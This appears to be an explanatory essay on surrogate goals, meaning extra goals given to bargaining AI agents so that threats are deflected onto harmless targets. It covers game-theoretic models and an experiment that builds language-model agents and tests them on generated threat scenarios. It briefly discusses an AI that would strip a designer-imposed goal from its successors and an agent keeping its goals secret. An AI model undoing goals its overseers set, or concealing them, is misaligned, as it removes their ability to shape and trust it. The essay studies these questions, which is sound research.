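# Making Surrogate Goals Credible Without Changing the Bargain

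## What a surrogate goal is and what the other side must believe

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person or organisation gives to an agent bargaining on its behalf, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner values. If bargaining breaks down and the other side carries out its threat, the damage falls on something the owner doesn't care about. The idea comes from research on conflict between AI systems, where whoever builds an agent has some say in its goals.

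*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. A firm has handed some of its decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the firm's business unless the firm leaves the local market. So the firm builds its agent to mind the rival burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the rival spending $100 on those advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn $100 instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the rival loses $100 and the firm is unharmed.

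The firm is the principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and it has delegated the bargaining to its agent. The firm and agent together are the target, and the rival is the threatener. In this literature, a threat is an announcement that the threatener will do something harmful, which it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the target makes a concession by giving something up. A rival that would run the advertisements anyway, because they bring in customers, is just competing and has no reason to burn money instead. The advertisements are the original threat, and burning money is the surrogate threat.

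Suppose, for illustration, that leaving the market would cost the firm $200 and gain the rival $200, and that the advertisements would cost the rival $100 to run and the firm $500 in lost trade. Suppose too that the agent gives in to such threats 60 percent of the time and that the rival always carries out a threat the agent refuses. Threatening the advertisements then earns the rival an average of 0.6 × $200 − 0.4 × $100 = $80 and costs the firm an average of 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $500 = $320. If the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead, and the agent still gives in 60 percent of the time, the rival still averages $80, but the firm's average loss falls to $120 because the firm loses nothing when the money is burned.

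The remaining $120 is the cost of conceding, which a surrogate goal does not reduce. The firm still gets threats and still sometimes leaves the market. Baumann, who named the idea in the 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, states there that a surrogate goal does not prevent the loss of resources to extortion or the risk that an extortionist grows more powerful on the proceeds. It removes the worst outcome, in which the threatener carries out the threat. The target needs other defences against the remaining harms, and can combine them with a surrogate goal.

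### Where the idea comes from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the research group's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann, who credits a conversation with Oesterheld, published the first post about them in 2017.

In Baumann's own example, an agent wants money but cares even more about staying alive, which exposes it to threats of the form "pay me or I'll kill you". It therefore changes its utility function (the score it gives to outcomes and tries to maximise) so that it also cares intensely that nobody creates a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Such spheres don't turn up by accident, so the new goal rarely interferes with the old ones. An extortionist can now threaten to create one instead of threatening to kill the agent. Baumann doubts that people could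 adopt such a goal on purpose, though he wonders in a footnote whether fierce reactions to the burning of flags or holy books already work a bit like surrogate goals. He thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

Yudkowsky (2017) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, starting from a different worry. An AI that contains an exact description of what humans value also contains a description of the worst thing anyone could do to them. A single error that reversed the sign of its goals could make the AI pursue that outcome, and an extortionist could threaten to bring it about. The obvious fix is to tell the AI that the worst possible event is for a piece of paper to bear a particular meaningless string of characters, so that extortionists would threaten to write that string instead.

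Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail. The AI would notice that anyone who might produce the piece of paper would do so only because its own goals single the paper out, so it would want to leave that item out of the goals of any successor it built. Baumann accepts that this incentive exists, and adds that the agent might also adopt another surrogate to protect the platinum sphere. He answers that the agent has to fix its new values in place, for instance by caring intrinsically about keeping them. He admits that nobody quite knows how to implement this, but does not consider the problem insurmountable. The objection seems weaker against an agent that cannot rewrite its own goals. Where it does apply, it is partly about belief, since a threatener that expects the agent to drop the goal soon has little reason to target it.

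### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. An SPI is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whichever of the strategies under consideration they would originally have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term and illustrates it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to press the claim, and neither parliament knows what the commissions will choose. If both countries send troops, they fight a war worth −3 to each. So the parliaments jointly instruct their commissions to send a leader without an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were the war. Each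 commission then faces the same choice with the same apparent stakes, and should presumably decide as it would have before. But where there would have been a war, the two leaders make rival speeches, an outcome worth 1 to each country. Every other outcome is worth what it was.

This approach is attractive because the parties have to agree on very little. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, where each player does best by holding firm while the other swerves, and both do very badly if neither swerves. The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will want to if each expects the other to swerve anyway, and a player who doesn't expect this still has a reason to claim they do. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement because the players don't have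 to agree on what would have happened without it.

The same holds for the firm and its rival. If the agent gives in with probability *p*, moving the threat from advertisements to burning saves the firm (1 − *p*) × $500 on average and costs the rival nothing, whatever the value of *p*. The firm could instead offer the rival a fixed sum to go away, but Oesterheld and colleagues observe that to set the sum, it would have to work out what the rival would otherwise have done.

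All of this assumes that *p* is the same for both threats. For the two commissions, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play games of identical structure in the same way. Whether the firm's agent has the same *p* for both threats depends on how someone built the agent, and the rival may well doubt that it does.

### Four combinations of goal and belief

What the rival threatens depends on what it believes about the agent's goals. Baumann considers what happens when that belief and the truth come apart. With the figures used above, the possibilities are these:

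| Has the agent adopted the goal? | Does the rival believe it has? | What the rival threatens | Rival's average result | Firm's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Advertisements | +$80 | −$320 |
| No | Yes | Burning $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Yes | No | Advertisements | +$80 | −$320 |
| Yes | Yes | Burning $100 | +$80 | −$120 |

If the firm's agent has no surrogate goal and the other side doesn't believe it has one, the original bargain is unchanged. The firm bears the cost of conceding when its agent gives in, and the much larger cost of the advertisements when its agent refuses.

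If the agent has no surrogate goal but the rival thinks it does, the rival threatens to burn money and the agent doesn't care. The agent refuses every time and the rival loses its $100. This is the best row in the table for the firm, so Baumann asks why the firm shouldn't just pretend. He replies that the rival might see through the pretence and go back to the original threat. The rival can also draw up this table, so it knows that a firm whose agent has no surrogate goal gains the most from being believed. The firm's word alone should therefore count for very little.

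If an agent really has adopted the surrogate goal but its rival thinks this is a ruse, the rival will make the original threat. Baumann thinks the target is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about its original goals and responds to threats against them as before. But that depends on the version of the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a variant in which the agent also becomes less willing to concede to original threats, to push threateners towards the surrogate. If a rival misses all this and threatens the advertisements anyway, the firm has an agent more stubborn than it wanted. At a concession rate of 30 percent, the firm's average loss rises from $320 to $410.

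The surrogate goal works as intended only when the agent has it and the rival believes the agent has it. The rival's prospects are then unchanged, and the firm is $200 better off. Even then, the rival is indifferent between the two threats and might pick the advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on SPIs therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the new goal than about the old one.

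Even a small doubt about whether the surrogate goal is real can change which threat the rival makes. Suppose the rival is 95 percent sure that the goal is real and expects the agent to refuse outright if it isn't. Threatening to burn the money is then worth about $71 to the rival, compared with $80 for the advertisements, so it chooses the advertisements. If the two threats cost the same and the agent treats them alike, any doubt makes the rival prefer the original threat, unless the surrogate threat has some other advantage that makes up for the risk.

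An agent with a genuine surrogate goal may also be reluctant to convince others that the goal is genuine. Baumann points out that once the agent truly dreads the platinum sphere, it has a strong incentive to keep this secret, because others who found out could threaten it. It is therefore easier for the agent to announce the change before making it.

### Convincing the threatener that nothing has changed

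The more familiar way to deal with threats is to commit never to give in. If the firm could bind its agent to refuse every demand and the rival believed it, the rival would expect to lose $100 and gain nothing by making a threat, so it wouldn't make one. The firm would lose nothing, which is better than any honest surrogate goal can do for it. But the rival would go from $80 to zero, which gives it a motive to resist such commitments. Baumann worries that threateners might punish targets for making them, to discourage others, and that the punishment would fall on what the target really cares about. He says the argument isn't decisive and that a commitment not to yield may still be worth having.

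A surrogate goal does not make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has less reason to fight it. But the evidence for it has to be more precise. A target that wants a reputation for refusing threats can use almost any evidence of stubbornness, and looking more stubborn than it is does no harm. With a surrogate goal, the rival will go back to threatening advertisements if the firm's agent looks too stubborn about the surrogate threat, and the firm becomes a more inviting victim than before if the agent looks too soft. If the agent gives in to the advertising threat 60 percent of the time, the rival has to believe that it will give in to the threat of burning money very nearly 60 percent of the time too. The firm must convince the rival of this despite its own apparent interest, because once the rival has switched to the money-burning threat, the firm would prefer its agent to refuse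 every time.

"Your prospects are unchanged" contains three separate claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The rival must believe, among other things, that the agent will concede as readily to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat of corresponding cost. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this concession equivalence. If the agent gave in to the threat of burning only 30 percent of the time, the rival would lose $10 on average by making it.

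The surrogate threat must also cost the rival no more than the original. If an agent treated both threats alike but minded only the burning of $150, the rival would be left with $60 on average and would prefer the advertisements. Whether the surrogate costs more depends on the rival's own circumstances, and Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that a threatener may know more about these than its target does.

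The target may also have hardened its demands against every kind of threat. Because a firm knows that refused threats will no longer hurt it, it might let its agent hold out more often. Suppose the concession rate drops from 60 to 40 percent for both the advertisements and the burning. The agent still treats both threats identically, and both still cost $100, but the rival now averages $20 whichever threat it makes. Tests that compare the agent's responses to the two threats would not detect this. The rival would need to know how the agent would have bargained otherwise. One version of that requirement, participation independence, is that the agent demands no more than it would have if the rival had never gone along with the surrogate goal.

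## Choosing the goal and the cost of the substitute threat

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines concession equivalence precisely using a cost ratio, the threatener's cost of carrying out the original threat divided by its cost of carrying out the surrogate threat. A target's policy is concession-equivalent at a ratio of *r* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener *r* times as much. At a ratio of 2, the firm's agent is as likely to concede to a threat to burn $50 as to an equally credible threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements.

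The equivalence applies only to threats that are "equally credible", so the agent can refuse more often if it has good reason to think that the rival is bluffing about the burning. But the equivalence must hold "whatever the demand". An agent would fail if it matched its responses when the rival wanted it to leave the market but ignored every burning threat that came with a smaller demand.

Equal costs would leave the threatener indifferent between the two threats, so the Center on Long-Term Risk uses the unqualified term "concession-equivalent" only for a ratio very slightly above 1. Any threat the threatener carries out is then less bad for both sides. Neither side has a reason to change its demands, except that the threatener might raise its own very slightly, in proportion to the tiny saving.

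The definition concerns the target's behavior. A target can satisfy it by actually disliking the burning of money, which is a surrogate goal in the strict sense, or by keeping its existing preferences and following a rule for answering threats.

The target doesn't have to work out whether conceding is wise, which is a hard question. Its agent should simply concede to surrogate threats as often as it already concedes to original threats. A firm whose agent gives in to original threats 60 percent of the time may well be giving in too often, but the agent should still give in to surrogate threats at that rate. If the agent never concedes to original threats, it should never concede to surrogate threats either. Oesterheld and colleagues, who built such agents from language models, say they were not trying to make the models respond rationally to threats.

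The target has to know its default, which is harder when it can do more than concede or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a firm that answers a hostile advertising campaign with a positive one. It's unclear what the matching response to a burning threat would be, since there is no damage to repair. They also point out that a threat between two parties may draw in a third, whereas a simple surrogate threat may leave the third party unaffected. In such cases, they suggest matching results instead of individual responses, by measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

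### What kind of goal works

An agent given a new goal will normally spend effort on it that could have gone to its existing goals. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to have no effect when nobody is making threats, which he calls non-interference. He suggests also specifying a temperature or an irregular shape, to make an accidental match even rarer than with his platinum sphere. Burning money meets this condition less well, because people occasionally burn banknotes for their own reasons. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that an agent might waste resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. But outsiders will find it harder to believe that an agent has a surrogate goal if the goal never affects its ordinary behaviour.

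The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original goals. If an agent that fears death threats chose "prevent murder" as its surrogate, an extortionist could threaten both goals with one death threat, so the agent would have gained nothing.

Even when the goals are independent, a threatener can attack both at once. The rival might threaten both to burn $100 and to run the advertisements, because a bigger threat puts more pressure on the firm. Baumann warns that caring more about the surrogate than about the original goal is not enough to prevent this. He suggests a surrogate goal that comes in degrees and has no upper limit. If the agent dreads larger spheres more, an extortionist who wants to make a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the agent's life.

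A threat to burn money can be made larger or smaller. If the firm's agent minds each further dollar burned as much as a further dollar of advertising, a rival that wants more leverage can threaten to burn $200 instead of $100. If the agent were indifferent to any burning beyond $100, the rival would have to add advertisements. To give the rival a reason to threaten burning rather than advertising, the cost ratio has to stay slightly above 1 over the whole range of threats the rival might make.

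An unlimited scale fits less well when the original harm has a maximum, as death does. If doubling the size of the sphere makes the agent much more willing to give in, the extortionist has gained a source of pressure that death threats never offered. Concession equivalence would require the agent's concern about the sphere to level off at the same maximum. But then an extortionist who wants a bigger threat may be tempted to add the original threat. I don't see a goal that avoids both problems in every case, so the designer has to judge which is more likely.

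Baumann's remaining criterion is how a surrogate goal affects the appeal of threatening the agent. He calls a goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. The platinum sphere may be threatener-friendly, because death threats are illegal and making a sphere is not. He aims for a neutral goal, since a friendly one helps extortionists gain resources and a hostile one invites punishment.

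A goal that is neutral today may not stay neutral. New mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries could use up the platinum. The cost also differs between threateners. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate's exposure to threats to change with circumstances much as the original goal's does, while the two goals remain independent. He suggests a "surrogate goal function", a rule that picks a surrogate for each situation so that threats stay as attractive as they were.

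If the substitute threat is to burn money, its cost automatically matches part of the original threat's cost. If advertising prices double, $100 buys half as many hostile advertisements, so the agent becomes less willing to concede to a threat to spend $100 on them, and also less willing to concede to a threat to burn $100. But only the money spent is matched. Smearing a competitor can also bring a lawsuit or a bad reputation, which burning one's own cash mostly doesn't, so the rival may risk less by burning the $100.

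### Goals that switch on under threat

Baumann thinks a dormant goal, which becomes active only when someone threatens the agent, is a more elegant way to avoid interference. The agent would mind a platinum sphere only if somebody made it to carry out a threat. An agent with a dormant version of the money-burning goal could ignore the art installation. Baumann also thinks an agent still following its original goals would have no incentive to remove the trigger.

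The trigger has to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann says is quite difficult. Both can take the form "do this or I'll do that". They differ in whether the speaker would have any interest in doing "that" if announcing it could gain nothing from the target, and the words alone don't show this.

The difference between a threat and an ordinary statement of plans can be small, as the instructions that Oesterheld and colleagues gave their models show. Their examples of effective threats include a competitor who will open a store in the same city unless it gets a 15 percent discount, and an employee who will join a rival firm unless they get a raise. But the store might be profitable anyway, and the other job might pay better. If so, neither announcement is a threat under the paper's definition.

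If the trigger misses a real surrogate threat, the agent ignores it, and the threatener learns to go back to the original threat. If the trigger goes off too easily, the agent starts making concessions to people who were only negotiating.

A very specific surrogate goal makes detection easier. In one of their methods, Oesterheld and colleagues ask a model to look only for someone trying to extract something by threatening to burn their own banknotes. The instructions exclude natural hazards, wasteful spending, and burning other valuables or anyone else's money. Hardly anybody burns their own cash in ordinary business, so a demand backed by the prospect of doing so is almost certainly a threat. The agent still faces difficult cases at the next step, when it has to decide what the threatener would otherwise have threatened and how it would have responded itself.

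Baumann also describes a more ambitious goal, in which the agent dreads something that its principal would welcome. For example, the firm's agent might dread the rival giving $100 to the firm's favourite charity. If the agent refused the rival's demand and the rival carried out the threat, the charity would benefit. But unless the goal is dormant, the agent will work against something the principal wants, and Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

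He also suggests defining the goal indirectly, as whatever surrogate the agent would choose if it could work out all the details. The designer then doesn't have to specify the surrogate, which is difficult. But threateners would also have to work out what the ideal surrogate is before they could threaten it, and if they couldn't, they might go back to threatening the original goal.

### When several targets have something in common

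A death threat against one person also puts pressure on relatives who want that person to live. Baumann considers a family whose members each adopt a different, unrelated surrogate goal. A threat against one of these goals puts pressure only on the person who holds it, so an extortionist who wants to pressure the whole family may prefer the death threat.

Sharing a surrogate goal causes trouble when the agents' original goals overlap only partly, because an agent may then lose resources to threats that would otherwise have mainly concerned someone else. For example, if every firm in a city had an agent that minded any competitor burning money, a rival could threaten them all at once by threatening to burn $100. Without the shared goal, it would have needed to threaten each firm with separate advertisements.

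Baumann proposes mapping original goals to surrogate goals in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that agents with similar goals get similar surrogates. He doesn't know how agents would coordinate on a mapping. They could keep their surrogates distinct by using long random numbers, but to match surrogates without communicating, they would need an obvious common choice. Agents may also have reasons to depart from the mapping. An agent might pick a rare surrogate that attracts few threats, or a common one if the agents that share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

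### How much a doubtful threatener needs

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target can use a cost ratio above 1 to make up for the threatener's doubts about the surrogate goal. The threatener risks being ignored, but it loses less if it has to carry out the threat.

The necessary discount depends on how much the threatener doubts. In an invented example, a demand is worth $300 to the threatener, and the target concedes with probability 0.4. The threatener always carries out its threat if the target refuses, and carrying out the original threat costs it $100. The original threat is therefore worth 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 to the threatener.

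Suppose the threatener is 80 percent sure that the target is concession-equivalent and otherwise expects no concession at all. Its chance of a concession is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If carrying out the surrogate threat costs *s*, making that threat is worth 0.32 × $300 − 0.68 × *s*. For this to be at least $60, *s* must be no more than $36 / 0.68 = $52.94, a cost ratio of about 1.89. The target has to treat a surrogate threat costing about $53 as it would treat an original threat costing $100.

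The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives these results:

| Threatener's confidence in the equivalence | Most the surrogate threat may cost | Cost ratio | Threatener's average result if the equivalence is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100.00 | 1.00 | $60 |
| 90% | $75.00 | 1.33 | $75 |
| 80% | $52.94 | 1.89 | $88 |
| 70% | $33.33 | 3.00 | $100 |
| 60% | $15.79 | 6.33 | $111 |
| 50% | $0 | no finite ratio | $120 |

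Below 50 percent, the threatener would prefer the original threat even if the surrogate cost nothing to carry out. The target could make the surrogate act profitable for the threatener, but then the threatener would want to do it whether or not the target gave in, so it would no longer work as a threat.

The last column shows what the discount costs the target. At 80 percent confidence, the threatener thinks it is getting the same $60 as before, but it gets about $88 if the target really is equivalent. The threatener's doubt has made threats against the target more attractive, which may lead to more of them. A threatener that learns from experience will become more confident, so a target that never adjusts the ratio will keep paying extra after the doubt is gone.

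A discount can make up for less doubt when the demand is larger or the threat is cheaper to carry out. The target can save the threatener at most its average cost of following through, which is 0.6 × $100 = $60 here. Doubt costs the threatener a share of its expected gains from concessions, which are 0.4 × $300 = $120. If the demand were worth $3,000 and everything else stayed the same, those gains would be $1,200, and the threatener would have to be at least 95 percent confident before any discount could work.

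How much the surrogate threat can cost also depends on what the threatener expects if the equivalence is false. If it thinks a target without true equivalence would still concede 20 percent of the time, the surrogate threat can cost up to $75 at 80 percent confidence, instead of $52.94.

### When only the threatener knows its costs

A target can't set the cost ratio accurately if it doesn't know what each threat would cost the threatener. Baumann noted in his 2018 post that if the threatener had no private information about these costs, the target would need to make the surrogate only infinitesimally more attractive. If the threatener does have private information, it may make the original threat because the surrogate, which the target thought would cost slightly less, looks more costly to the threatener.

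*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. The target first decides whether to give in. If it does, it loses *R* and the threatener gains *R*. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to follow through. If the threatener follows through, the target loses *T* and the threatener loses *C*. If the threatener backs down, both get zero. Baumann assumes that *T* is larger than both *R* and *C*.

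If carrying out the threat has a positive cost *C* and both sides know it, the threat isn't credible. The target refuses, and the threatener backs down because following through would only lose it money. Baumann makes threats credible by replacing −*C* with a payoff θ that only the threatener knows. This payoff can be positive, for instance because following through earns the threatener a useful reputation. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat when θ is at least zero. The target therefore gives in if the cost of conceding, *R*, is less than the damage from the threat, *T*, times the probability of follow-through. If *R* is $200 and *T* is $500, the target gives in when it thinks that probability is above 40 percent.

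Baumann then adds a surrogate goal, which he assumes is perfectly credible. The threatener's private payoff from carrying out the threat is θO for the original threat and θS for the surrogate, and the threatener picks the surrogate whenever θS is greater than θO. If *q* is the probability that the threatener carries out a threat, the surrogate goal saves the target *q* × *T* × P(θS > θO) on average, where P(θS > θO) is the probability that the threatener picks the surrogate.

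But a threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat is also in a stronger position to bargain. Baumann measures this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. He sets the disagreement payoffs at −α*T* for the target and −α*C* for the threatener, where α, between 0 and 1, is the threat's credibility.

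If the target pays *R*, it gains α*T* − *R* compared with disagreement, and the threatener gains α*C* + *R*. The solution maximises the product (α*T* − *R*)(α*C* + *R*). Its derivative with respect to *R* is (α*T* − *R*) − (α*C* + *R*), and setting that to zero gives

*R* = α(*T* − *C*) / 2.

If *T* = $500, α = 0.5, and following through costs the threatener $100, the target pays 0.5 × $400 / 2 = $100. If the cost falls to $50, the target pays $112.50, and if it falls to zero, $125. Each dollar cut from the threatener's cost raises the payment by α/2 dollars, or 25 cents here. *T* stays at $500 when the threat moves to the surrogate goal, because the agent minds the surrogate harm as much as the original harm, even though its principal does not.

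The loss from adopting the surrogate goal is therefore α(θS − θO)/2 whenever the surrogate threat has the lower cost, and zero otherwise. Baumann admits that the right disagreement point is debatable and says he is mainly interested in the general shape of the result. The bargaining formula also uses the threatener's actual cost, although the model assumes at the start that the target doesn't know it. The formula therefore fits best if the target learns the cost during the negotiation.

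Baumann illustrates the trade-off by giving θO and θS normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and raising the average of θS. The table below applies his formulas to invented figures, with one standard deviation worth $50, *T* = $500, *q* = 0.4 and α = 0.5.

| Average discount on the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener picks the surrogate | Average harm avoided | Average bargaining loss |
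|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $100 | $7 |
| $50 | 76% | $152 | $15 |
| $100 | 92% | $184 | $26 |
| $150 | 98% | $197 | $38 |
| $200 | 99.8% | $200 | $50 |

The first $50 of discount deflects another 26 percent of threats and costs the target about $8, while the last $50 deflects less than 2 percent more and costs over $12. With these figures, the best average discount is about $125. A target facing more damaging threats should offer a larger discount, because the harm avoided grows with *T* while the bargaining loss does not.

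Baumann concludes that a target can't make its bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still have a high probability of deflecting the threat. He adds that for some values of *T*, *q* and α, no surrogate goal may be worth adopting. This isn't strictly true in his normal example, where the benefit of a sufficiently unattractive surrogate always slightly exceeds the bargaining loss. But the threatener would choose such a surrogate so rarely that the benefit could be negligible.

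### When the threatener can't gauge the target

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener that is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability here covers how much the target cares about the goal, what it would cost to follow through on the threat, and how third parties would react. Both sides know how uncertain the threatener is, so neither has private information. The threatener makes the surrogate threat only if doing so gives it higher expected utility than making the original threat.

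A threatener may prefer to target the original goal even if the surrogate is more vulnerable on average. Suppose the threatener knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 100, and thinks that the surrogate's is either 40 or 180 with equal probability, an average of 110. If the threatener's utility rises in proportion to vulnerability, it threatens the surrogate. It does the same if its utility rises with the square of vulnerability, because squaring gives more weight to the possible 180. But if its utility rises with the square root, the surrogate has an expected utility of about 9.87 and the original has 10, so it threatens the original. Baumann shows that whenever the surrogate might be less vulnerable than an original whose vulnerability is known, some threatener would prefer the original, even if the surrogate is more vulnerable on average.

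He works out how large the gap has to be when vulnerability follows a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of log vulnerability, and the threatener's utility be vulnerability raised to a power *a*. The threatener picks the surrogate if μ + *a*σ²/2 is higher for the surrogate than for the original.

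Suppose the original goal's vulnerability is known exactly and σ is 1 for the surrogate. Baumann's condition then implies that a threatener with *a* = 0.5 needs the surrogate to be at least 28 percent more vulnerable on average. With *a* = 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. At *a* = 1 the threatener compares only the averages, and above 1 it accepts a surrogate that is less vulnerable on average, because it values the chance of a very large payoff.

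Baumann's most worrying case is a threatener with utility 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is vulnerability. This threatener does terribly if the target turns out to be almost invulnerable, but it gains little if the target is highly vulnerable. With σ = 1, the surrogate has to be about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original on average. With σ = 2, it has to be about 55 times as vulnerable, which would be a severe loss of bargaining power.

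The required premium falls quickly as the uncertainty shrinks. For the same cautious threatener, reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the factor from 2.7 to about 1.3. Good evidence about the agent could therefore let the target concede much less. But Baumann suspects that a target has more influence over the average of the threatener's estimate than over its spread. He also says it is unclear whether real threateners have preferences that produce such strong trade-offs.

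The two models call for different remedies. Evidence about the target helps when the threatener can't tell how the agent will respond, but not when the target doesn't know the threatener's costs. In the second case, burning money helps a little because everyone can see that burning $100 costs $100, but the target may still not know the rival's true cost of running the advertisements.

### Yielding less to original threats

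Instead of making the surrogate threat cheaper, the target can have its agent give in less often to original threats than to surrogate ones. Oesterheld and colleagues first tested the version in which the agent responds equally to both, partly because they think that version is harder to implement. They say their methods extend easily to the unequal version.

In the example with the $300 demand, a threatener that is 80 percent confident that the equivalence is real sees a 32 percent chance of a concession to the surrogate threat. If either threat costs $100 to carry out, the surrogate threat is worth $28 to the threatener. The target can leave that cost alone and instead lower its concession rate for original threats from 40 percent to just under 32 percent. If the threatener believes this change too, it will prefer the surrogate threat. If the equivalence is real, the threatener then averages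 $60, the same as before anyone adopted a surrogate goal. With the discount, it would have averaged $88.

However, the threatener expects only $28 when it makes its decision, so the change is hostile from its point of view. If its confidence falls below 62.5 percent, it expects to lose money on either threat. The target has then nearly committed to resisting threats, which Baumann associates with a risk of punishment.

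The variant also does worse than the discount when a threatener ignores the surrogate goal. Suppose conceding costs the target $300 and the original threat would do $500 of damage. At the old concession rate of 40 percent, an original threat costs the target $420 on average. At the variant's rate of 32 percent, it costs $436. The discount doesn't change how the target responds to original threats, so the average loss stays at $420.

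A target that expects competent but somewhat doubtful threateners therefore has a reason to yield less to original threats rather than pay the threateners a discount. The discount is safer if the target expects that many threateners have never heard of the surrogate goal. The extra $16 is small here because the threatener is already 80 percent confident. At 65 percent confidence, the target would have to lower its concession rate to 26 percent, and each threat from someone who ignored the surrogate would cost it $448.

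## Building an agent that treats both threats alike and testing it

An agent that treats both threats alike has to give in to threats against its surrogate goal as often as it would to threats against its original goal, and that rate varies from one threat to the next. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of getting language models to do this. They know of no earlier experiment on surrogate goals.

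In one test scenario, a company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it will instead burn the same amount of its own money if he refuses. The model must recommend that David either give in or refuse.

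### Four ways to build the agent

The simplest method is to give the model a prompt, or written instructions, before the scenario. The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to hurt the user. Short labelled examples help the model tell surrogate threats from other text, such as "My mail containing $1000 is on fire", which is not a threat, or a threat to spend money on ice cream, which is not a surrogate threat.

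People often teach a language model a new task by putting examples of correct answers in the prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues left these out because no single answer is correct here. For a threat that calls for a 25 percent concession rate, they might have needed one example of giving in and three of refusing. The right rate also depends on what each model would have done anyway, so each would have needed its own examples.

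The second method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on pairs of inputs and outputs. Ideally, the developer would record how likely the model is to concede to each original threat, then train it until it was equally likely to concede to the matching surrogate threat. But outsiders can't access these probabilities for most of the leading commercial models. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, computing the probability of its final answer also takes far too much computation.

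The researchers therefore sampled the model's answers to the original threats, including the written reasoning, and trained the model to give the same answers to the surrogate threats. None of these answers mentions surrogate goals, so the model was learning to respond to a threat of burning money with reasoning about, say, rumours. The training worked surprisingly well, although this mismatch could have confused the model.

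They also tried training GPT-3.5 on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates than GPT-3.5, so they discarded some of its answers until the proportions matched GPT-3.5's. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in to a threat 2 times out of 10, they kept two concessions for every eight refusals. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers still worked better.

The third method divides the task into three steps and calls the model separately for each:

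1. **Detection.** The model decides whether somebody in the scenario is threatening to burn their own money to extract something.
2. **Translation.** If so, the model rewrites the scenario, replacing the burning with the threat that the threatener would otherwise have made, at the same cost. It leaves everything else alone, including any hint that the threatener is bluffing.
3. **Response.** The model reads the rewritten scenario and answers it like any ordinary threat. If the detection step found no surrogate threat, the model answers the original text.

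Each call starts with a fresh context, so the model receives only the text for that step. When it decides what David should do, that text describes rumours and doesn't mention burning money. If detection and translation were perfect, the agent would concede to both threats at the same rate, because the responding model would receive the same text in both cases.

If a model did all three steps in one context, that context would reveal that the real threat was harmless before the model answered. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that this would make the model less likely to give in. They also suspect that language models imitate the style of the text they have just processed, so an explanation of surrogate goals might lead the model to answer in the style of a game theory text.

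The fourth method uses the same three steps but fine-tunes a model to do the translation. The researchers trained it on the surrogate and original threats from 71 scenarios and kept 30 for testing.

### What the models did by default

Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, on topics ranging from shoplifting to trade wars and military coups. People reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them. Every scenario has an original threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless threat, such as spending the same sum baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

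Some models initially seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, so the researchers wrote a longer prompt that produced more varied behaviour. They told the models that giving in is sometimes rational, and that they should always give in to highly effective threats.

The models also gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as frequently as with the original threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text probably contains very few pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves unless another character pays $100, the other character probably has a reason to mind.

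This would have ruined the experiment, because a model that yields to every threat treats original and surrogate threats alike without having a surrogate goal. Anybody can also exploit such a model. So the prompt also told the models to ignore any threat that doesn't harm the user, for example when an agent threatens to waste its own resources on useless actions unless the other side submits.

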